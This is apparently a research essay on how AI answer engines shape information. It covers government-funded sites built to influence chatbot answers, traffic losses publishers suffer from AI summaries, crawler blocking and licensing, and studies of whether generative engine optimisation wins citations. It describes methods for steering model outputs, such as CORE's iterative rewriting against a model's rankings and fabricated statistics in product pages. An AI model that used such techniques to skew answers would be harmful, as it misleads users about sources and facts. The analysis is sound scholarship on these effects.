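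Israel has continued to buy persuasion campaigns. Shaw (2026) reported in *Israel Hires Trump Fundraising Vendor for 'Persuasion Pilot'* that Starboard, a political vendor with its own network of conservative news sites, registered in late October 2026 to run a $500,000 campaign for Israel. Answer engines draw heavily on news coverage, so stories on sites like these could appear in AI answers even if nobody planned it.

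Spending a lot does not guarantee that a government gets what it wants. Ynet's *Israel hired Trump's former digital guru to sway MAGA over Iran deal* (2026) summarises a Time magazine investigation that found frustration in Jerusalem with Parscale's work, including the complaint that "things have only gotten worse." The complaint was about American opinion, which depends far more on the war in Gaza than on any website, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot part of the campaign worked. But it suggests that officials who had paid for the campaign could not point to a clear success.

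### The contractors' defence

Piro's co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, told Politico that the firm adds "accurate, sourced facts" to the public record and rebuts false claims about Israel, according to Responsible Statecraft. The Hanover Institute says on its website that it leaves its reports unsigned because institutional publishers commonly omit bylines, a finding should be judged by its sources, and the subject attracts harassment. It also says the reports are not anonymous in the sense that matters, because a notice on each page names the firm responsible and the Justice Department holds a copy of every report. Clock Tower X described its work in its June filing as part of a campaign against antisemitism. Parscale and the firms he paid did not respond to Cleveland-Stout and Sweet's requests for comment.

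Parts of this defence are fair. Governments have always published their side of an argument, and a candidate like Lloyd also wrote a page hoping a chatbot would use it. Piro registered, while companies that plant favourable rankings on other people's blogs often disclose nothing. The reports don't always follow the Israeli government's line. One called foreign funding of universities a weak explanation for antisemitic incidents, although Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has promoted that explanation.

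The defence is weaker on presentation. Lloyd published his page on a website under his own name, while Israel's material appears under the name of an institute that sounds American and independent. Alice Lee, an analyst at the disinformation tracker NewsGuard, called the site "a perfect mimicry" of a credible American think tank. According to 404 Media, the reports cite real studies but do not link to them, so it is harder for readers to judge the reports by their sources, as the institute recommends. Rosenberg has also advertised on LinkedIn a Piro service that shapes how AI models describe a brand. A firm could sell that service and still publish accurate facts, but selling it undercuts the idea that the reports exist only for the public record.

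### What disclosure revealed and what it missed

Because of the law, anyone can read which Israeli agency hired Piro, the names of the two officials it dealt with, the price of each part of the first order, and the text of the reports. The U.S. Department of Justice's numbered list of Clock Tower X's publicity material had reached item 170 by 2 August 2026. Individuals have to register as well. One Piro subcontractor, a "digital strategist" named Hai Tran, reported a flat fee of $50,000, though The Jerusalem Post points out that the filings don't establish whether he worked on Hanover. A company that hires a GEO agency discloses nothing like this, and neither does a government that runs the work from its own offices.

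The filings are much vaguer about purpose. Piro described its task as "strategic communications and media relations services", and its agreement does not state that the aim was to influence AI. Reporters inferred that from the site's design and Piro's advertising. Clock Tower X's June schedule labels every payment of $4.5 million "Digital Advertising". The filings show how much Israel agreed to pay, but not how much of that was for AI answers or whether the engines' answers changed.

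The law puts the notice on the web page itself, so people who get the page's content through an AI answer often don't see it. In a test that Drop Site News published in July 2026, a user asked Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. Perplexity said yes, and its top source was allyvia.org, a Clock Tower X website. The site's footer names the State of Israel, but the answer gave no sign of this, according to YAC News. This was one answer from one engine, and a reader who followed the link and scrolled to the bottom would have found the notice, but few people follow links from AI answers.

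Engine companies could fix part of this. The notices on allyvia.org and the Hanover site share almost the same wording, so software could detect them and show the government's name beside the link. That would help only with agents who comply, and an agent who hasn't registered has no reason to label anything. Politico (2026) reported that Thomas Pauken II, an American who had worked as a journalist for Chinese state media, pleaded guilty in June 2026 to acting as an unregistered agent of the Chinese government in the United States, though the report does not connect his case with AI. If only registered agents' pages carry a warning, readers may trust other pages more than they should.

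## The view that producers of knowledge lose their income

Piro collects its fee for the Hanover Institute's website whether or not anyone visits it, but a newspaper needs visits to sell advertisements and subscriptions. When an answer engine combines both in one summary, Israel still gets much of what it paid for, but the newspaper gets no visit. People who hold the fourth view think this difference matters more than competition for citations, because it affects who can afford to find things out.

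Suppose visits pay for 80 articles on a subject and interested parties pay for another 20. If AI answers remove a quarter of the visits and publishers cut back in proportion, the 80 articles fall to 60. The interested parties' share then rises from 20% to 25%, even if they spend no more and nobody lies.

### The Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet model

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), two economists at Columbia University, present a mathematical version of this argument in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*. They treat news as a public good. Someone who reads an investigation can pass it on for free, so the people who produced it rarely collect its full value. Newspapers dealt with this by selling their readers' attention to advertisers, and the economists model what happens when an intermediary takes some of that attention.

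The model has producers and consumers. Producers, which include newspapers, broadcasters and specialist websites, each decide how much true and false content to publish. Consumers decide how much time to spend on new information. Some can always tell true from false, and the rest can't tell at all. AI companies make no decisions, and AI enters only as a change in four quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | What Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet expect AI to do |
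|---|---|---|
| λ | Share of reading time that goes to intermediaries and not to producers' own pages | Raise it |
| γ | How efficiently people find, process and pass on information | Raise it |
| θ | Cost of false content relative to true content, between 0 and 1 | Lower it |
| ω | Share of consumers who can tell true from false | Probably lower it |

Producers earn money in proportion to the time people spend on their own pages. Readers spend more time when there is more to read, but each extra article adds less time than the one before, and producers' costs rise faster than their output. Each producer publishes until the next article would cost more than it brings in. If all content is true, the amount of new information is:

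new information = [(1 − λ) × v ÷ c]^(1 ÷ (ε − σ))

Here v is the value of new information to readers and c is the cost of producing it. The exponent depends on how steeply costs rise with output (ε) and how much reading time grows with the supply of news (σ). A higher λ always reduces the total. Information also goes out of date, so society's stock of it settles at the level where new work just replaces what expires.

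Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet graph their model using simple values for ε, σ and the other quantities. Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.4 then cuts new information by a quarter at first. Scarcity makes news more valuable, so production recovers a little, and the stock of information ends up about a fifth smaller. If λ goes much above one half, the stock falls to zero, because producing information from almost no existing knowledge costs more than producers can earn from readers' attention. The economists call this an information collapse. They chose the values for illustration, so one half is not an estimate of the real threshold.

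Greater efficiency (γ) could help or harm. It makes reporting cheaper, but it also makes being first with a story less valuable, since everyone else soon has it. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet compare the stock of information to a pie and γ to the share of it each person can reach. When AI arrives, everyone's share grows at once, and people praise the technology. The pie may then shrink slowly as producers quit, and people can end up knowing less than before.

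False content costs less to produce but attracts only the readers who can't recognise it. If both groups of readers value news equally, the condition for producers to publish nothing false reduces to ω + θ > 1. When the sum is lower, the false share of new content is:

false share = 1 − [ω ÷ (1 − ω) × θ ÷ (1 − θ)]^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

If 60% of readers can spot a false story and a false story costs half as much as a true one, the two proportions add up to 1.1 and nobody publishes falsehoods. If AI lowers the cost of a false story to 30% of a true one's, the sum falls to 0.9 and, with the σ of 0.5 used in the graphs, 59% of new content is false. If the proportion of discerning readers then falls to 50%, the false share rises to 82%. AI could also help readers check claims, so its effect on the proportion of discerning readers is uncertain, but the economists think people rarely verify what they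 read.

λ appears in neither the condition nor the formula for the false share. In the model, people who publish lies live on visits too, so an intermediary that takes readers away shrinks true and false content in the same proportion. The model therefore doesn't establish that lost visits favour paid persuaders. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet say that ideological motives could enter as if they were income, but the revenue in their equations still comes from visits. To get the result in the 80-and-20 example, someone has to add a group of producers whose pay doesn't depend on visits, as Piro's doesn't. That is a small and realistic addition, and in my example the persuaders' material could be entirely accurate.

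Several other assumptions make the model more pessimistic than reality. It leaves out subscriptions, grants and licence fees. Producers in the model face no later penalty for lying, though a newspaper known for inventing stories would lose readers. Its AI companies make no choices, so they can't hold back to protect their own supply of news. The economists note that a single dominant company might hold back, while competing ones might not. They also believe that AI's mistakes protect producers for now, since people who distrust an answer go back to the source. Evidence that people seldom click through to sources suggests that this protection is already weak.

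The economist Wei Li (2025), commenting on the paper in *Discussion of “The impact of AI and digital platforms”*, asks for a threshold separating intermediaries that take readers away from those that bring new ones, since earlier news aggregators did some of each. A rough threshold follows from the formula for new information. If λ rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the ratio of value to cost has to rise by a third to keep production where it was. Li also asks for at least a crude calibration, because without one nobody can tell how large the effects are or which of the four quantities matters most. She adds that AI lets liars pick out the people most likely to believe them, including some who would normally spot a falsehood.

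Li also distinguishes research from news. Advertising pays for news, while grants, patents and subscriptions pay for research, so a hydrologist on a grant loses no income when an engine summarises her paper. Li warns that research could end up in the same position as news if answer engines become the usual way to reach it and researchers can no longer show that their work is used or charge for it. The independent hydrologist in the earlier budget is already worse off because she has no grant.

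### What AI summaries do to visits

The best measurement comes from a randomised experiment in Agarwal and Sen's *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026). The 1,065 participants, all Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, installed a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension removed AI Overviews without leaving a gap on the results page, and most participants didn't notice. Another group saw Google as usual. On searches that triggered an overview, people clicked on 0.61 ordinary results per search when it was hidden and 0.38 when it was shown, a drop of 38%. On searches that triggered no overview, the number of clicks was the same in both groups, which is good evidence that the overview caused the difference.

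In a later account of the same experiment, Agarwal and Sen put the drop at 39.8% and the rise in searches that ended without a click at 34.5%. Publishers lost visits, but clicks on Google's ads didn't change. People who saw overviews were no more satisfied with their searches, and links inside the overviews supplied about 8% of all clicks. *Investigating Click Behaviors*, which tracked ordinary browsing, found that people used those links even less.

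*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed 900 Americans for a month and found that they clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with AI overviews.

The 38% applies only to searches with an overview. Those made up about 42% of searches in the experiment, so if the other searches bring about as many clicks each, the loss across all searches is nearer 16%. The participants were also active desktop users who were paid to take part, and phone users may behave differently.

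Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) measured the effect on a much larger scale in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, comparing about half a million English Wikipedia articles with their German and French versions. Google turned on AI Overviews for all American users in May 2024 but not in Europe until 2025. Visits from search to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and by 4.82% relative to the French, or about 100 million visits a month. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's readers are in the United States. If the whole loss came from them, American visits from search dropped by 12% to 14%, close to the 16% above. The comparison can't rule out some other change in 2024 that affected only readers of the English articles, and overviews have become more common since.

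Some sites gain from AI overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which Reddit communities received more comments, from more people, after the overviews appeared. Overviews link to Reddit far more often than its rank in ordinary search results would suggest, which is true of few publishers.

News sites have lost visits too, though later than many people predicted. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, found no collapse in visits after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. After August 2024, however, visits to 30 large newspaper sites fell by 13.2% relative to the hundred largest retail sites. AI summaries may account for only part of the fall, because Google also changed its ranking system that month, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Chatbots do little to make up for the lost visits. Briefly's *AI sources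 like ChatGPT account for less than 1% of publishers' pageviews* reports data from Chartbeat, which measures traffic for publishers. Publishers expect to lose 43% of their search traffic within three years, according to IPPR's *Revealed*, but they have an interest in the issue.

All these studies measure visits, not income. If a site gets half its visits from search and loses 16% of those search visits, its total visits fall by 8%, and its advertising income falls by about 8% if every visit earns the same. A site that depends on subscriptions loses less income at first, but fewer potential subscribers visit it. Zhao and Berman found that newspapers increased their use of advertising and targeting technology by 50.1% relative to retail sites, which would fit an attempt to earn more from each remaining reader.

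The strongest evidence so far against the fourth view is that newspapers have not stopped hiring journalists. In Zhao and Berman's data, editorial jobs made up a growing share of newspapers' advertised vacancies after ChatGPT's launch. Vacancies are an imperfect guide, because a newspaper can advertise one post while cutting others, and newsrooms may take years to shrink after their income falls. But nobody has yet shown that AI answers have reduced the amount of reporting.

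### Who blocks AI crawlers

Many publishers have responded by telling AI crawlers not to access their sites, and more reliable publishers do so more often. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026) checked the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, as classified by the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check, for rules about 63 AI crawlers. They also requested each site's home page while posing as one of Anthropic's crawlers, to see whether the server would refuse.

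| | Reputable news sites | Misinformation sites |
|---|---|---|
| Working sites with a valid robots.txt file | 3,179 | 493 |
| Of those, sites that bar at least one AI crawler | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| AI crawlers named in the file, on average | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| Servers that refused ClaudeBot | 24.8% | 25.6% |
| Servers that refused both Anthropic crawlers tested | 16.9% | 9.8% |

The share of the reputable sites with a ban rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. In July 2024, 26 of them barred Perplexity's crawler completely, a month after news reports that it was ignoring such files.

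The last two rows show that misinformation sites blocked ClaudeBot about as often as reputable ones did, even though hardly any had asked it to stay away. The two groups therefore differ more in what they ask of crawlers than in the access they actually allow. Hosting or security companies may have set the blocks on misinformation sites without the owners giving them much thought. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not check how crawlers respond to a ban, or which sites are in any model's training data.

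A smaller American study found a similar pattern by political leaning. PSG Consulting and Innovating for the Public Good's *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* (2026) describes a study of 153 news and political outlets and 27 crawlers by Dewey Square Group, a Washington public affairs firm. Sites rated very low for accuracy were about 90% open to the crawlers, while highly rated sites were less than 50% open. Far-right sites were almost 80% open, and centre-left sites less than 40%. The typical centre-left outlet barred all seven of the most important crawlers, while the typical conservative outlet barred none. The sponsors want Congress to regulate AI and announced the results in a press release, but the findings point in the same direction as those of the larger study.

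### Does blocking remove a site from the answers?

A publisher can block the crawlers that collect training data, the ones that fetch pages for answers, or both. Blocking training crawlers affects the training of future models but doesn't remove text that a developer has already copied. Blocking the crawlers that fetch pages should remove a site from retrieval, but whether it does depends on the engine.

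The BBC has tried to block several AI companies. Digital Journal reports that ChatGPT appears to comply, which leaves Britain's most popular news outlet out of the country's most popular chatbot. *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Perplexity cites the BBC widely despite the block. PPC Land describes a study by the marketing firm BuzzStream in which 70.6% of the leading news sites that block ChatGPT's live crawler still appeared in AI citations. The sites may have been in the engines' training data, or the engines may have found their articles republished elsewhere.

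Using estimates for 8,082 news and media sites over four years, Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026) found in *LLMs as Gatekeepers* that sites that barred Perplexity's crawler received 46% to 48% fewer visits from Perplexity than they otherwise would have. Those visits moved mainly to the largest publishers that still allowed the crawler, and to a smaller extent to reliable ones, so a small newspaper gains little when a national one blocks it.

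Their data also weaken the fear that blocking leaves AI engines with only unreliable sources. The sites still open to ChatGPT and Perplexity became less reliable on average as good outlets blocked access. But in 2025, the sites that readers reached through AI engines had better accuracy scores than those they reached through ordinary search, at 1.68 to 2.18 against 2.50, on a scale where 0 is best and 10 worst. Academic journals received 10% to 16% of the visits from AI engines and only 1.7% of those from search. These figures cover only visits, and engines may also use claims from less reliable sites that nobody clicks on. Still, the engines seem to select sources well enough to make up for much of the loss of good outlets.

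A publisher that blocks Google's search crawler to stay out of AI Overviews also disappears from Google's ordinary results. ElBermawy (2026), in *The New Readers*, analysed 31 million AI citations for the marketing firm Goodie and concluded that about half of all citations to news come from Grok, AI Overviews and DeepSeek, which offer no working way to opt out. Stronach, in *Study: Google AI Overviews slash clicks by 40%*, reports that Google has said it will test new controls for publishers in Britain and then extend them worldwide. If a publisher uses these controls, an overview written from other sites will still appear above its link.

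Some crawlers ignore the rules. Nakashima (2026), in *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign*, describes a small newsroom in the San Francisco Bay Area that had to find another way to block them. Southern (2026), in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*, reports that Reuters and Time now refuse all AI crawlers except those on an approved list. Money helps publishers block crawlers, but Pachal (2026), in *Publishers are fighting the wrong battle against AI*, argues that even rich publishers can't keep every crawler out.

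Publishers that block AI crawlers can also lose human readers. Zhao and Berman first estimated that large newspapers lost 23% of their monthly visits after blocking the crawlers. In their April 2026 revision, which PPC Land summarises, the loss is about 7% of weekly visits within six weeks. They suspect that people who stop seeing a newspaper's name in answers also stop thinking of visiting it. The loss was smaller and statistically uncertain for sites ranked 51st to 100th, and the estimated effect was positive for those ranked 101st to 500th. Small sites can perhaps block crawlers without losing visits, but an AI company may not notice their absence.

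### Who gets paid

A publisher that can block AI crawlers can charge AI companies for access. PSG Consulting and Innovating for the Public Good count about a dozen large public licensing agreements with AI companies, which together are worth hundreds of millions of dollars and cover more than 50 publications. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI's agreement with the Journal's owner, News Corp, could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products. A year later, the Journal reported that Amazon's agreement with The New York Times was worth $20 million to $25 million a year.

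Publishers still waiting for a licensing deal with an AI company may not get one. Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, quotes a publishing executive who says talks with AI companies have all but stopped, and a consultant who considers the market effectively closed. Agarwal and Sen expect licensing to favour large publishers because small ones lack bargaining power. Columbia Journalism Review reports the same worry about a newspaper in Paducah, Kentucky, because an AI company may not recognise its value to the town.

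Metered payment is meant to reach more publishers. TollBit, a start-up, lets sites quote crawlers a price, which they can pay or refuse, and says that more than 7,000 publisher sites have installed its system. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and carries their traffic, offered a similar charge for each crawl in 2025. In July 2026 it switched to paying publishers only when their material contributes to an answer, with the search companies Ceramic.ai and You.com as its first partners. That scheme is still in beta. Google and Microsoft are testing similar ones. Pachal, who advises publishers on GEO, gives no figures for what any publisher has earned from these schemes.

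The change from paying per crawl to paying per use could cost publishers a lot. Pachal cites research by the marketing firm AirOps in which only about 15% of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved appeared in its final answers. If a scheme pays only for those pages, the price per use has to be nearly seven times the price per crawl to bring in the same money. Publishers' income also depends on how the buyer defines a contribution, since an engine can use a page's facts without citing it.

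Other companies already sell publishers' pages without necessarily paying the publishers. Exa, a data broker, crawls the web and charges AI developers $1 for the full text of 1,000 pages. Even if the hydrologist received all of that, engines would have to fetch a page of hers 500,000 times to cover the $500 it cost her to write. Few people will ever ask about her river, so no plausible rate per use would pay for her work. An open-access licence may also let anyone reuse her journal article for free, provided they credit her.

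Charging developers for each use may even add to the advantage that persuaders' free pages already have, unless developers decide that quality is worth paying for. Small publishers could bargain together for a better price, and governments could fund some of the work directly, but existing schemes provide for neither.

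## Does optimisation win citations?

Most publishers have no deal with an AI company, but they can still try to win citations, and agencies charge up to $1,500 to write a page designed to do so. If the spending works, those with the biggest budgets can buy the largest share of the answers. Otherwise, their advantage must come from something else, such as a name that appears in the models' training data or coverage on other people's websites. Sceptics think most of the spending is wasted, because little has changed since ordinary search.

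### What the search companies advise

Google, the largest search company, is among the sceptics. In May 2026, it announced a guide for website owners that includes a section on GEO myths (Google, 2026). Google tells owners they can ignore llms.txt files, special markup, and advice to rewrite pages for AI or break them into small chunks. It also says plenty of content does well "without any overt SEO at all". The Decoder's *Google says GEO and AEO are a myth* quotes the guide as calling optimisation for AI search "still SEO".

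Microsoft agrees only in part. Its *Optimizing Your Content for Inclusion in AI Search Answers* (2025) says that "traditional SEO is still essential", but also recommends question-and-answer blocks, lists, tables and schema markup, which is hidden code that labels a page as something such as a product or a review. Microsoft has since rewritten its guidelines for website owners to treat citations in its Copilot assistant as a separate goal, according to Search Engine Journal.

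Both companies know their own systems better than any agency does. But Google has a reason to discourage people from trying to influence its answers, because it has to fight spam. Its guide also covers only Google Search, so it doesn't establish what works on ChatGPT.

### Rewriting a page the engine already has

The sceptics' best-known evidence is *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave a model a question and a handful of documents, rewrote one document, and recorded how many places earlier the answer cited it. They tried nine kinds of rewriting, most from the founding GEO experiment, on about 1,900 questions in six domains, from video games to news. Only three of the 54 combinations of method and domain produced a statistically significant gain. All three were in product recommendations, and none of the methods helped with factual questions. Adding statistics,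 which had done well in the founding experiment, moved pages down by about half a place on ordinary web questions.

Puerto and colleagues found that the best method, putting a short summary for AI at the top of the page, moved a retail product up by 0.36 places on average. Moving the unaltered page to the top of the list that the model read gained 2.77 places. They call this the effect of SEO, because a search engine's ranking normally sets the order of that list. However, they simulated the high ranking, so the result measures its benefit without showing how much it would cost to get. The tests used two small models from 2024.

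The founding experiment measured how much of the answer a page supplied, whereas Puerto and colleagues measured how early the answer cited it. Rewriting a page can raise one measure without raising the other. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) similarly argues that citation statistics can disagree merely because they average over different things.

Unlike those two experiments, *SAGEO Arena* (2026) tested whether a rewrite makes a page harder to find, as in the earlier example of Lloyd's page. It simulated the whole process from search to answer with 171,003 documents. According to Martinez, rewriting only the body text made pages about 9% less likely to be among the first 20 retrieved and cut their final citations by about 6%.

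*Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* reports a more favourable result for GEO. The researchers invented 80 brands and published six versions of each brand's product on a public website, one original and five rewritten by different GEO methods. They gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the addresses and asked for a ranking. A method called CORE, which tests its text against a model's rankings and revises it until it ranks higher, came first for 66% to 76% of the brands, compared with the 17% expected by chance. No other method came within 56 percentage points of it on any engine.

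This is good evidence that persistent testing can win once an engine is reading the page, but it has limits:

- The researchers supplied the addresses, so the engines did not have to find the pages.
- All five methods rewrote the customer reviews as well as the product description, which an honest seller can't do.
- CORE had already used ChatGPT's rankings to improve its text, although it also won on the other two engines.
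- Anthropic's Claude, which read the same text without web access, ranked CORE's version last on average.

The method that added statistics produced 80 product descriptions, and an automated checker flagged all of them for figures that the specifications did not support.

### Pages of the same website

In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) studied what happens when engines choose from the whole web, which laboratory tests can't show. They put the same questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity every day for 90 days, from late June to late September 2026, and collected 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations. Of the questions, 651 were about home internet in the United States, a market with a few large brands. The other 55 were about software, sold by many small firms, that helps architects and builders write proposals.

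The simplest analysis would compare pages that have a block of frequently asked questions (FAQ) with pages that don't. Suppose a famous site has 100 pages that each get 40 citations, and 80 of them have an FAQ block. An obscure site has 100 pages that each get 4 citations, and 20 of them have the block. Pages with the block average 32.8 citations and pages without it average 11.2, but only because the famous site uses the block more often. The block makes no difference on either site.

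Chen and Koudas avoided this by comparing each page only with others on the same website:

log₂(1 + citations) = level of the website + Σ (effect × page feature) + remainder

The first term accounts for everything the site's pages share, such as the site's reputation, which leaves only the differences between pages on the same site, such as two articles by the same internet provider.

| Practice | Difference in citations, comparing all pages | Difference within the same website |
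|---|---|---|
| FAQ block | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Schema markup | +7.5% | −5.3% |
| Faster page (by one standard deviation) | +11.7% | −1.1% |

All the figures in the middle column are statistically significant, but none in the right-hand column are. FAQ blocks appeared on 43% of pages in the most-cited quarter of websites and 23% in the least-cited quarter, much as in the invented example. The software market showed the same pattern. Pages with FAQ blocks had 22.5% more citations when compared across websites, but 1.9% fewer when compared with other pages on the same website.

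Earlier studies had reported citation gains from page structure. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026) mentions a study of 1,100 pages in which tidy code and fresh metadata best predicted citation, but notes that the study did not control for the website.

Pages still got more citations when their title or one of their paragraphs closely matched a question in the set. A page whose best paragraph matched one standard deviation better than average, or better than roughly five pages in six, got 15.5% more citations than others on its site. For titles the figure was 14.1%. A page can therefore benefit from stating and answering the question people ask, whether or not it is laid out as an FAQ.

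The comparison covered only pages that engines had cited at least twice, so an FAQ block might still help a page get its first citation. Other differences between pages of one site, such as how many people link to them, could also have affected the results, which is why Chen and Koudas call their results associations. They did not test Microsoft's Copilot, so Microsoft's advice could still be right for its own product.

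A website that changes its own pages can measure the effect more directly. In January 2026, Glasp rewrote titles and summaries on its question-and-answer pages about YouTube videos, and added new pages that AI crawlers had been requesting. Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026), who work for Glasp, found in *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* that monthly visits from ChatGPT to those pages were 6.1 times as high by May. But visits to the rest of the site, which Glasp had not changed, were 3.5 times as high, because more people were using ChatGPT.

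After allowing for this growth and for earlier trends, they estimate that the changes multiplied visits by 1.82. But when they pretended that the changes had happened on earlier dates, they found jumps nearly as large, and the result was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.16). A marketer comparing the lowest day with the highest could have reported a 38-fold increase.

### Why retrieval matters more than the page

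Page features explain little of why one article on a site gets more citations than another. In the home-internet data, all fourteen features together explained 2.8% of that variation on ChatGPT. Chen and Koudas then sent the same questions through OpenAI's developer interface, which lists the searches ChatGPT runs and the pages they return. How often a page appeared in those results and how high it ranked explained 32% of the variation. All 22,315 pages ChatGPT cited had appeared in its search results.

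The comparison needs careful reading because retrieval is a step towards citation. A page that ChatGPT finds every day will be cited more than one it finds once a month, and matching the question helps a page partly by getting it found. The 32% shows where the engine makes its choice but doesn't show how to influence it. In the smaller software market, the figures were 30% and 10%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

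ChatGPT retrieved about 26 pages for each question and cited three. It cited 44% of the pages at the top of its own list and 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th. Order alone explains part of this gap. When Chen and Koudas gave the model behind ChatGPT the same eight sources in different orders, it cited a source 60% of the time when that source came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model showed no such effect, so the large advantage C-SEO Bench found for the first source may not apply to every engine.

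The results also count against the sceptics' claim that ordinary SEO is enough. For the queries ChatGPT wrote, 97% of the pages it retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results and 99% from Bing's top 30. Even on Gemini, which uses Google Search, 93% of cited pages were missing from Google's top 50. About half of ChatGPT's pages came from websites that appeared somewhere in Google's top 50, so a site's standing in search may still help. These results don't contradict Google's guide, since Chen and Koudas did not test AI Overviews or AI Mode.

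Links from other websites, long central to SEO, also seem to matter more on some engines than others. A page with one standard deviation more websites linking to it got 34% more citations on Gemini but only 4% more on ChatGPT. Chen and Koudas counted the links after the citations, so some of the links may have resulted from the page's visibility.

### How long a citation lasts

A publisher that wins a citation may not keep it. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) found that 67% of cited pages changed from one day to the next in June, in a small sample of 41 question-engine pairs. For ten questions put to ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity, two engines usually cited none of the same pages.

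Much of this daily change is noise that averages out. Chen and Koudas counted each page's citations separately on odd and even days, and the two counts agreed closely over 90 days. The underlying pattern also drifted. Chen and Koudas split the period into six two-week windows and measured how much each pair of windows shared of the variation in citations between pages of the same website. For ChatGPT, windows two weeks apart shared 40% of this variation, and windows ten weeks apart shared 14%. Gemini was steadier, at 47% and 29%, while Perplexity fell from 22% to zero.

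The drift comes mostly from the engines, which write new queries for every answer and get different search results over time, so it is a weak reason for agencies to sell monthly updates. Within a site, pages got only about 5% fewer citations for each standard deviation of age, and the effect was not consistent. The four renewals a year in the earlier budgets may therefore bring little benefit unless the facts have changed. Citations can also outlast the page. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a 15-day test, the Chinese assistant Doubao still cited posts after the researchers had deleted them.

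### A contest in which everyone pays

Even a method that works may stop helping once rivals adopt it. Suppose ten equally good sources compete for the attention of people who ask the same question, and each source's share is its weight divided by the total weight, so each has 10%. If one source doubles its weight by improving its page, its share rises to 2/11, or about 18%. If all ten double their weight, each share returns to 10%.

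| Sources that double their weight | Share of each that does | Share of each that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10% |
| One | 18.2% | 9.1% |
| Five | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Nine | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| All ten | 10% | – |

Suppose ten sources equally share attention worth $1,000 a month, and each can double its weight for $40 a month. The first to do so gains $82 before the cost. Once the other nine have doubled, the last source can raise its share from 5.3% to 10%, which is worth $47, so it pays too. All ten are then back at 10%, but each has $60 left instead of $100. A source that stopped alone would save $40 and lose $47.

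Economists call this a Tullock contest. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives the share of the prize that equal rivals spend when they can choose any level of effort:

share of the prize spent = (1 ÷ γ) × (N − 1) ÷ N

Here N is the number of rivals, and γ measures how steeply costs rise with effort. Ten rivals together spend 90% of what the attention is worth if costs rise in proportion to effort (γ = 1), and 45% if costs rise with the square of effort (γ = 2).

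Rivals rarely value attention equally, and the one that values it most gets the largest share. With two sources and costs proportional to effort, each gets a share proportional to what the attention is worth to it. If an answer about a dietary supplement is worth $4,000 a month to the company that sells it and $1,000 to a patients' charity, the company gets 80% of the attention, however good the charity's page is.

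Experiments have found the same erosion. In C-SEO Bench, the gain per page fell steadily as the share of competing pages using a method rose from one in ten to all of them, and ended near zero. This is partly because only one page can be cited first. *Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested competition on the founding experiment's questions by rewriting up to four of the five pages in each set. The paper's system reads the rival pages, then chooses a combination of rewriting techniques. Without competition, it raised a page's share of the answer from 20% to 33%, compared with 23% for the best single technique. Its gain also shrank more slowly than those of other methods as more rival pages were rewritten. The work came from Capital One, a large bank, which suggests that large companies might be able to afford such systems first.

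Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, formalise the contest as a game. Each publisher starts with the document it would like to publish, and can move it closer to what the engine rewards. Its payoff is its share of the attention minus a cost for moving away from the original:

payoff = share of attention − λ × distance from the original document

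The shares always add up to one, so the publishers' combined payoff is one minus whatever they spend on changes. As a group, they would do best to change nothing. Dekel and colleagues also prove that if the engine gives all the attention to the closest document, at least one publisher may always have a reason to rewrite again. The same can happen when an engine first retrieves a few documents and then writes from them, as real ones do.

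Readers may still gain from this spending if publishers compete by answering questions more clearly. But in a simulation by Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), described in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, a seller rewrote its pages over five rounds to win citations while the engine tried to detect manipulation. The pages accumulated unsupported claims, and the answers became less useful than they would have been without optimisation. Defence is difficult because good and manipulative pages often share features, so penalising those features also penalises good pages.

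As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose that the engine reward rewrites that make checkable facts, such as a battery's life in hours, easier to find. In their simulations, this approach beat the best alternative defence by 12.1 points on a score combining protection and usefulness. But the engine only compares a page's new version with its old one, so a page that was false from the start could still earn the reward.

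### What each actor can expect

These results suggest that the hydrologist can skip most of what agencies sell. She needs a title and a paragraph that answer the question in the words people use, which takes about an hour per page. Chen and Koudas found that when ChatGPT ranked two pages equally, it was more likely to cite the shorter one and less likely to cite a Reddit thread or a comparison article. Their questions were commercial, so this may not hold for floods, but it is somewhat encouraging for people who publish short, original work. Few others write about her river, so she also faces little competition for citations.

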